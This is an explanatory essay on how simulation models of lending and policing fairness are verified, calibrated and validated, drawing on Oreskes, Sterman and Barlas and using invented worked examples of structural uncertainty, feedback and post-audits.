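A bank can measure one number in its simulation by asking refused applicants whether they applied again. It still has to judge whether all the other numbers are accurate and whether the simulation includes the right causes. Modellers divide this work into verification, calibration and validation, but they don't agree on what these words mean. Rykiel (1996) noted that some ecologists call validation essential while others call it impossible.

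Programmers use "verification" to mean checking that the code solves the equations correctly. Comparing the results of different time steps with the exact answer, as in the earlier example of a bank with 200 borrowers, is verification. Even a perfect match would not be evidence that real borrowers behave according to the equations.

Calibration means adjusting a model's numbers until its output matches the recorded data. Modellers often calibrate a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz point out in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that the model usually does badly on the second part, so the modellers adjust it again. They have then used the second part for calibration too, and have no data left to test the model on.

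Barlas (1994) defines validation in *Model validation in System Dynamics* as building confidence that a model is useful for its purpose. A model could therefore be good enough for a bank to predict which of two rules will cause more defaults, but not how many defaults there will be in 2040.

### Two explanations for the same five years

Suppose the gap between two groups' average credit scores grows from 40 points to 49 in five years. One modeller blames a reinforcing loop. A wider gap means worse loan terms for the group with lower scores, which widens the gap by another 5% a year. A second modeller blames rising rents, which cost that group 2.14 points a year whatever the bank does. (All the figures are invented.)

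| Year | Gap in the records | Loop model | Rent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 42 | 42.0 | 42.1 |
| 3 | 44 | 44.1 | 44.3 |
| 4 | 46 | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 49 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| 10 | – | 62.1 | 59.3 |
| 20 | – | 101.1 | 80.7 |
| 20, if the bank breaks the loop after year 5 | – | 48.6 | 80.7 |

Both models match all five records to the nearest point, but by year 20 their results are 20 points apart. Their implications for what the bank should do differ even more. Equal loan terms would stop the gap from growing if the first modeller is right, but would make no difference if the second is right.

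The choice between loans and rents involves structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which variables and causal links belong in a model. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers, such as the 5%. In the loop model, if the gap started at exactly 40, any growth rate between about 4.94% and 5.14% would fit the records. These rates give a gap of 100 to 104 points in year 20. A modeller who reported that range would seem careful about uncertainty, but the rent model gives 81 points, far below the range.

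More data would help, because by year 10 the two forecasts are almost three points apart, a gap that could be visible in the records. But the bank would have had to wait another five years for that data, and its rule may have been doing harm in the meantime.

### Why nobody can prove a model of society true

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz use "verification" to mean demonstrating that a model is true, which is a stronger sense than programmers give the word. They argue that this is possible only in a closed system, where everything that affects the result is inside the model and known to be correct. Models of groundwater or nuclear waste sites don't meet this condition, unlike mathematical proofs.

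Their example is an author's promise to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, and the author goes out. The promise seems false until we learn that the author's mother has died. It was sincere but incomplete, because it left out events nobody had thought to mention. A forecast that credit scores will fall after a bank lowers its cut-off for loans is incomplete in the same way. If a new factory opens and scores rise, the modeller may not be able to tell whether the theory of lending was wrong or only the assumption that nothing else would change.

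A successful forecast also does not prove that the model is right, because another model may fit equally well, as in the table above, or two errors may cancel out. In Creager and colleagues' lending simulation, errors in two groups' repayment rates largely cancelled out, so the bank's total profit barely changed. Even the data depend on assumptions, for example when a modeller treats arrests as a record of crime.

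Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer the word "confirmation", which allows for degrees. The more successes a model has, and the more varied they are, the less likely it is to be badly flawed. They wrote about the earth sciences but expected the same to hold for many economic and artificial intelligence models.

This argument rules out certainty, which no empirical science has. It doesn't show that forecasts about lending or policing are worse than forecasts about groundwater. To show that, a pessimist needs premises specifically about societies.

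### Four reasons for pessimism, and how good they are

The case for pessimism can be put like this:

1. Nobody has seen what happens under a rule that nobody has tried.
2. People adapt to a new rule, and sometimes to the forecast itself.
3. Each society has only one history, so there are few cases to test a model against.
4. Small errors grow over a long simulation.
5. Therefore, nobody can know whether a simulated forecast of bias many years ahead is accurate.

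**Untried rules.** New rules usually overlap with past practice. For example, a bank that has sometimes lent to people with credit scores of 600 can learn from those loans before it lowers its cut-off from 620. *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (Raab, Boczar and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that people's reactions to a novel policy are generally hard to predict, and proposes learning about them in small steps. The bank could use a cut-off of 615 for some randomly chosen applicants and 625 for others, and see how many people from each demographic group continue to apply. The paper's algorithm uses such measurements to reduce the difference in participation between groups to a set limit, and then improves the firm's own results. Under certain conditions, it provably reaches a fair rule that no small change would improve.

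This is a good answer for rules close to the current one, but a trial of a 615 cut-off reveals little about a cut-off of 500. Raab and colleagues also assume that the same rule always leads to the same population of users. But in lending, defaults stay on record for years, so rules that the bank has since dropped still affect this month's applicants.

**People who adapt.** Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra care and exaggerates her symptoms to qualify. A model fitted to patients who did not know this would be wrong about her. Forecasts can also influence people directly. Suppose 20% of refused applicants would give up if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast makes another half a per cent give up. If the bank publishes a forecast of 20%, 30% give up. If it publishes 40%, the forecast comes true:

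20% + 0.5 × 40% = 40%.

So a forecast can be accurate even when people adapt to it, provided the modeller knows how strongly they respond. In this case, though, the accurate forecast doubles the number of people who give up. The modeller would also have to learn the "half a per cent" figure, most likely from earlier forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

In *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, Sterman (1983) compares a social system's history to a single run of a model that includes chance. For instance, in Ensign and colleagues' urn model of policing, two equally safe districts can end up with almost any split of patrols, so one city's records could not confirm or refute the model.

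Modellers can partly get around this by testing a model's parts. There is only one history of American lending, but millions of borrowers have defaulted, and credit bureaus have records of how their scores changed. Sterman recommends estimating a model's parameters from such detailed data, or from interviews and surveys, instead of fitting them to the totals the model is meant to explain, so that the totals can still be used to test it. Other banks and cities provide more histories, but fifty banks that use the same credit bureaus and go through the same recession are not fifty independent cases.

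Oreskes and colleagues warn that an error too small to affect a model's fit to past data can cause large deviations over a longer period. Sterman recounts Forrester's finding that even with a perfect model, a modeller who doesn't know the exact values of the random disturbances can't predict a social system's exact state beyond at most a quarter of its natural period. The natural period is the time the system takes to complete one full cycle, so if lending goes from loose to strict and back every eight years, the limit is two years at most.

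But some errors shrink over time. In the example of the bank with 200 borrowers, a fifth of the borrowers leave each year. If the modeller starts with 250 by mistake, the error of 50 shrinks to about 5 after ten years, because a balancing loop pulls both versions towards 500. An error in the average length of a loan persists. If loans last six years instead of five, the number of borrowers levels off at 600 instead of 500. Whether errors grow depends on which loops dominate and where in the model the error is. A forecast of a general pattern can be right despite errors that would make a forecast for a particular year wrong.

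These replies weaken the conclusion but don't overturn it. They apply best to forecasts of the next few years, to rules similar to the current one, and to effects that someone has measured separately. They do little to support a twenty-year forecast of an untried lending rule's effects in a market where a reinforcing loop dominates.

### The reply from system dynamics

System dynamics modellers mostly accept that they cannot prove their models true. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) cites Oreskes and colleagues with approval and says that modellers should aim for usefulness and keep testing. He adds that people who reject formal models still rely on models in their heads, which are often worse. He showed 172 people at MIT's business school a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute. Of these, 94% could tell when the most people entered, but only 42%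 could tell when the store was fullest, which was when the two curves crossed. Someone who gets this wrong is unlikely to work out how a lending rule will affect defaults over ten years without a formal model.

Sterman also thinks critics worry about the wrong errors. In his experience, results usually depend far more on a model's boundary, and on how it represents people's decisions, than on the exact values of its parameters, yet modellers rarely test the boundary. His main example is DICE, an influential model of the climate and the economy that the economist William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. Its equations put only 64% of carbon dioxide emissions into the atmosphere and left the other 36% unaccounted for. The model also let carbon leave the atmosphere for sinks that never filled up, whereas real oceans and forests absorb less as they take in more. With these errors corrected,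 a given amount of emissions causes more warming, which weakens Nordhaus's conclusion that the best carbon tax is low. Varying the tax or the growth rate would not have revealed the missing carbon. A later version of the model accounted for all of it. Social models can leave people out in much the same way, as Forrester's did when it stopped counting poor residents who left the city.

Sterman criticizes DICE on moral grounds as well as on accuracy. He calls it immoral that the model gives less weight to future generations, and no measurement could settle whether he is right.

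Usefulness is also an unreliable standard, because people can find a model useful for bad reasons. A lender may like a simulation because its results favor the rule the lender already wanted. Researchers face a similar temptation. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), describes a typical study in which researchers propose a model of how people respond, use it to reveal unfairness, and then suggest a fairer policy. If they also evaluate the policy in that model, its success depends on the same assumptions that produced the unfairness. Oreskes and colleagues consider models most useful for challenging what people already believe, and advise scientists to be suspicious when someone asks them to confirm a predetermined result.

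### What the standard tests can rule out

To keep "useful" from meaning "convenient", modellers need tests that a model can fail. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 of them in 1980. Sterman's 1983 paper lists tests of a model's structure, its behaviour and its policy recommendations. Six of them, applied to lending, look like this:

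| Test | Question | What a failure reveals | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent units | Do the units match on both sides of each equation, without made-up conversion factors? | An equation that makes no sense | Whether any causal link is real |
| Structure | Does each link agree with what loan officers, borrowers and researchers know? | A link that contradicts known facts | Links that nobody knows about |
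| Extreme conditions | If the bank makes no new loans, do defaults eventually stop? | Equations that only work near everyday values | Whether the everyday values are right |
| Boundary adequacy | Do the results change if the model includes people who gave up applying? | A model too narrow for its question | Additions that nobody thought to try |
| Reproduction of past behaviour | Does the model generate the past trend by itself? | A model that cannot explain the past | Other models that fit equally well |
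| Family member | With different numbers, does it also reproduce another bank's history? | An explanation that suits only one bank | Conditions that all the banks share |

Martin and colleagues' lending model would fail an extreme-conditions test, because its printed equations can produce more borrowers than there are people.

In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas shows why reproducing the past is a weak test of a model. He invented an epidemic and treated it as the real world. People caught the disease, recovered and later lost their immunity, so cases rose and fell about every 32 months while the population grew. He then built three models with deliberate mistakes, and all three closely reproduced the pattern of cases.

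The second model had the worst mistake. It assumed that immunity lasts for life, which removes the loop that causes the epidemic's swings. Barlas got the swings back by raising population growth and adjusting most of the other numbers. Three further tests exposed the problem:

| Change | Invented "real" epidemic | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recovers | Cases shoot up, then steadily decline | Cases continue to swing and grow |
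| Fertility halves | Cases grow more slowly, with the same swings | The time between peaks rises from 35 months to 60 |
| No population growth | Swings continue around a constant level | One rise and fall, then no more swings |

The last two rows also point to the cause, because a model probably explains epidemics incorrectly if its epidemics depend on the birth rate.

Barlas could fill in the middle column because he had invented the epidemic. A modeller of a real system has to find or predict those results. This is easier for extreme conditions than for ordinary ones, since anyone can say what happens to defaults if lending stops for good. The score gap in the earlier example is harder to predict. If the bank stopped lending, the gap would stop growing in the loop model but keep growing in the rent model, and it isn't obvious which model is right. To find out, the modeller would need a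 town where the bank had closed its branch and few people could borrow elsewhere.

Barlas therefore recommends testing the structure first, and checking how closely the model matches past patterns only once the structure seems sound. He also warns against relying on statistical significance. In the usual test, the model is assumed to agree with reality unless there is enough evidence against it. Only five years of data will seldom provide that evidence, so a poor model can easily pass.

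Past data still deserve a careful look. Featherston and Doolan, in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*, count the field's disagreements over the role of historical data among the criticisms that have some merit. Sterman's 1983 paper proposes splitting a model's average squared error into three parts:

(S̄ − Ā)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − r) s_S s_A

S̄ and Ā are the simulated and actual averages, s_S and s_A the standard deviations, and r the correlation between the two series. The first part measures whether the model is too high or too low on average, the second whether its ups and downs are too large or too small, and the third whether they come at the wrong times. In his model of the American economy, the typical error was 3.2% for national output and 2.5% for the share of people in the workforce. Timing accounted for 90% of the squared error for output, while being wrong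 on average accounted for 75% of the squared error for the workforce. The workforce error is more worrying, although it is smaller, because it suggests a consistent flaw in the model. A fairness simulation could be checked this way for each group separately, since an error that favours one group for years matters more than a larger one that comes and goes.

### Can a rough model show what matters most?

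She and colleagues ask less of a simulation, arguing that even an imperfect model of the environment can show developers which factors to concentrate on and which they don't need to deliberate about. This is plausible, because a model can rank factors correctly even when every number behind the ranking is somewhat wrong. But the ranking depends on which values the modeller tries and which links the model includes. Oreskes and colleagues also value models for exploring "what if" questions and showing where more data would help.

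The bank from the first section that approves both groups at equal rates shows how. Per 100 applicants, group A has 12 more repaid loans than group B and 12 fewer defaults, so the gap between their average scores grows each year by

0.12 × (points gained by repaying + points lost by defaulting).

A point more for repaying has exactly the same effect as a point more for defaulting. Yet two modellers who try different ranges will rank the two factors in opposite orders:

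| | Range for repaying | Range for defaulting | Effect of repaying on yearly growth | Effect of defaulting on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First modeller | 15 to 25 | 50 to 130 | 1.2 points | 9.6 points |
| Second modeller | 5 to 35 | 85 to 95 | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |

Neither modeller has made an arithmetic mistake. The ranking still shows which number is most worth measuring if the ranges reflect each modeller's actual uncertainty, but it shows very little if the ranges are just convenient round numbers. The same problem affected FairSense's ranking of discovery rates in policing.

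Leaving a link out of the model can also reverse the ranking of two remedies. Suppose the bank could either switch to the rule that gives people who would repay an equal chance of a loan in both groups, or persuade the credit bureau to reduce the penalty for a default from 90 points to 60. The table shows how fast the gap grows under each remedy, first in a model where refusals don't affect credit scores, and then in one where each refused applicant tries other lenders and loses 15 points.

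| Policy | Growth of the gap if refusals are harmless | Growth if a refusal costs 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal approvals, default costs 90 points | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Equal approvals, default costs 60 points | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Equal chances for repayers, default costs 90 points | 8.4 | 11.4 |

In the simpler model, changing the lending rule is the better remedy. With the extra link, reducing the penalty is better, because the new lending rule refuses 52 people in group B and only 32 in group A. A modeller who tested the harm from refusals only under equal approvals would miss this, because equal approvals means refusing 40 people in each group. The harm would then have no effect on the gap and would come last in any ranking of factors by their effect on it.

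So a rough model is more reliable for identifying factors to investigate than for ruling them out. If a simulation shows that the default penalty could matter a great deal, the bank has a reason to measure it, and at worst wastes some effort. If it shows that refusals don't matter, the bank may stop looking at them, even though the model may be missing the link that makes them important. She and colleagues' advice not to deliberate about the less influential factors is therefore riskier than their advice to focus on the influential ones. A bank could reduce the risk by repeating the analysis with several different structures, including some that its critics propose, and setting aside only the factors that make little difference in all of them.

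### Measuring feedback in real systems

Field studies can replace some of the guesses in these models with measurements. Fybish and Susnjak describe "performative power", a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its predictive systems. *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), by Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt, measured it for online search. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the researchers recorded how this affected the volunteers' clicks. The experiment measured how the system changes people's behaviour, but it did not complete the feedback loop by measuring how those clicks change the next version of the search engine.

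Wisconsin uses an early warning system to predict which pupils might not graduate, so that schools can help them. If the help works, it should make some of the predictions wrong. Juan Perdomo and co-authors examined nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) and found that the system was good at sorting pupils by risk. They then estimated the effect of its warnings by comparing pupils just on either side of the cut-off for a higher-risk label, who were otherwise much alike. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data could not rule out that they had no effect.

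In Wisconsin, the balancing loop in which warnings lead to help and help leads to graduation may have been weak or absent, even though the predictions were accurate. A simulation of a similar system should therefore include a run in which the warnings change nothing. The Wisconsin comparison applies only to pupils near the cut-off, so it cannot show how the warnings affected those at much higher risk.

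Jabri's study of police patrols used a similar idea and did find a measurable response. These studies suggest that the strength of feedback varies widely between settings, and that a modeller can't safely use an estimate from one setting in another.

### Checking a forecast after the fact

Measuring one link is still different from checking a whole forecast. Hydrologists check forecasts with post-audits, in which they compare an old forecast with what happened years later. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately, though some had matched past data well. Five audits are too few to give a failure rate, even for hydrology. The forecasts typically failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed unexpectedly. Several modellers had calibrated their models on records too short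 to cover the range of natural conditions. A bank with only five years of lending data, from a period without a recession, has much the same problem.

The lending test-beds cannot supply a track record of this kind because they simulate imaginary lenders, so there are no later events to compare the results with. Semsar and colleagues' policing simulation used real records from Baltimore, but it compared algorithms with one another inside the simulation. Neither approach can show how often a forecast of growing bias comes true.

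To make an audit possible, a bank would have to record its forecast before introducing a rule, including the expected gap between groups in each year and its assumptions about defaults, refusals and the wider economy. If the forecast proved wrong, the bank could rerun the model with the actual unemployment rate. If the new forecast matched what happened, the bank would know that the economy had caused the original error. Otherwise, the fault would more likely lie in the model of lending.

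A forecast is harder to check when it leads people to prevent what it predicts. If the simulation predicts a wide gap and the bank changes its rule as a result, the gap may never appear, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was right. The bank could test the early part of the forecast by introducing the new rule in some branches a year or two before the others and comparing them. But customers at the later branches would then spend longer under a rule that the bank expects to harm them.
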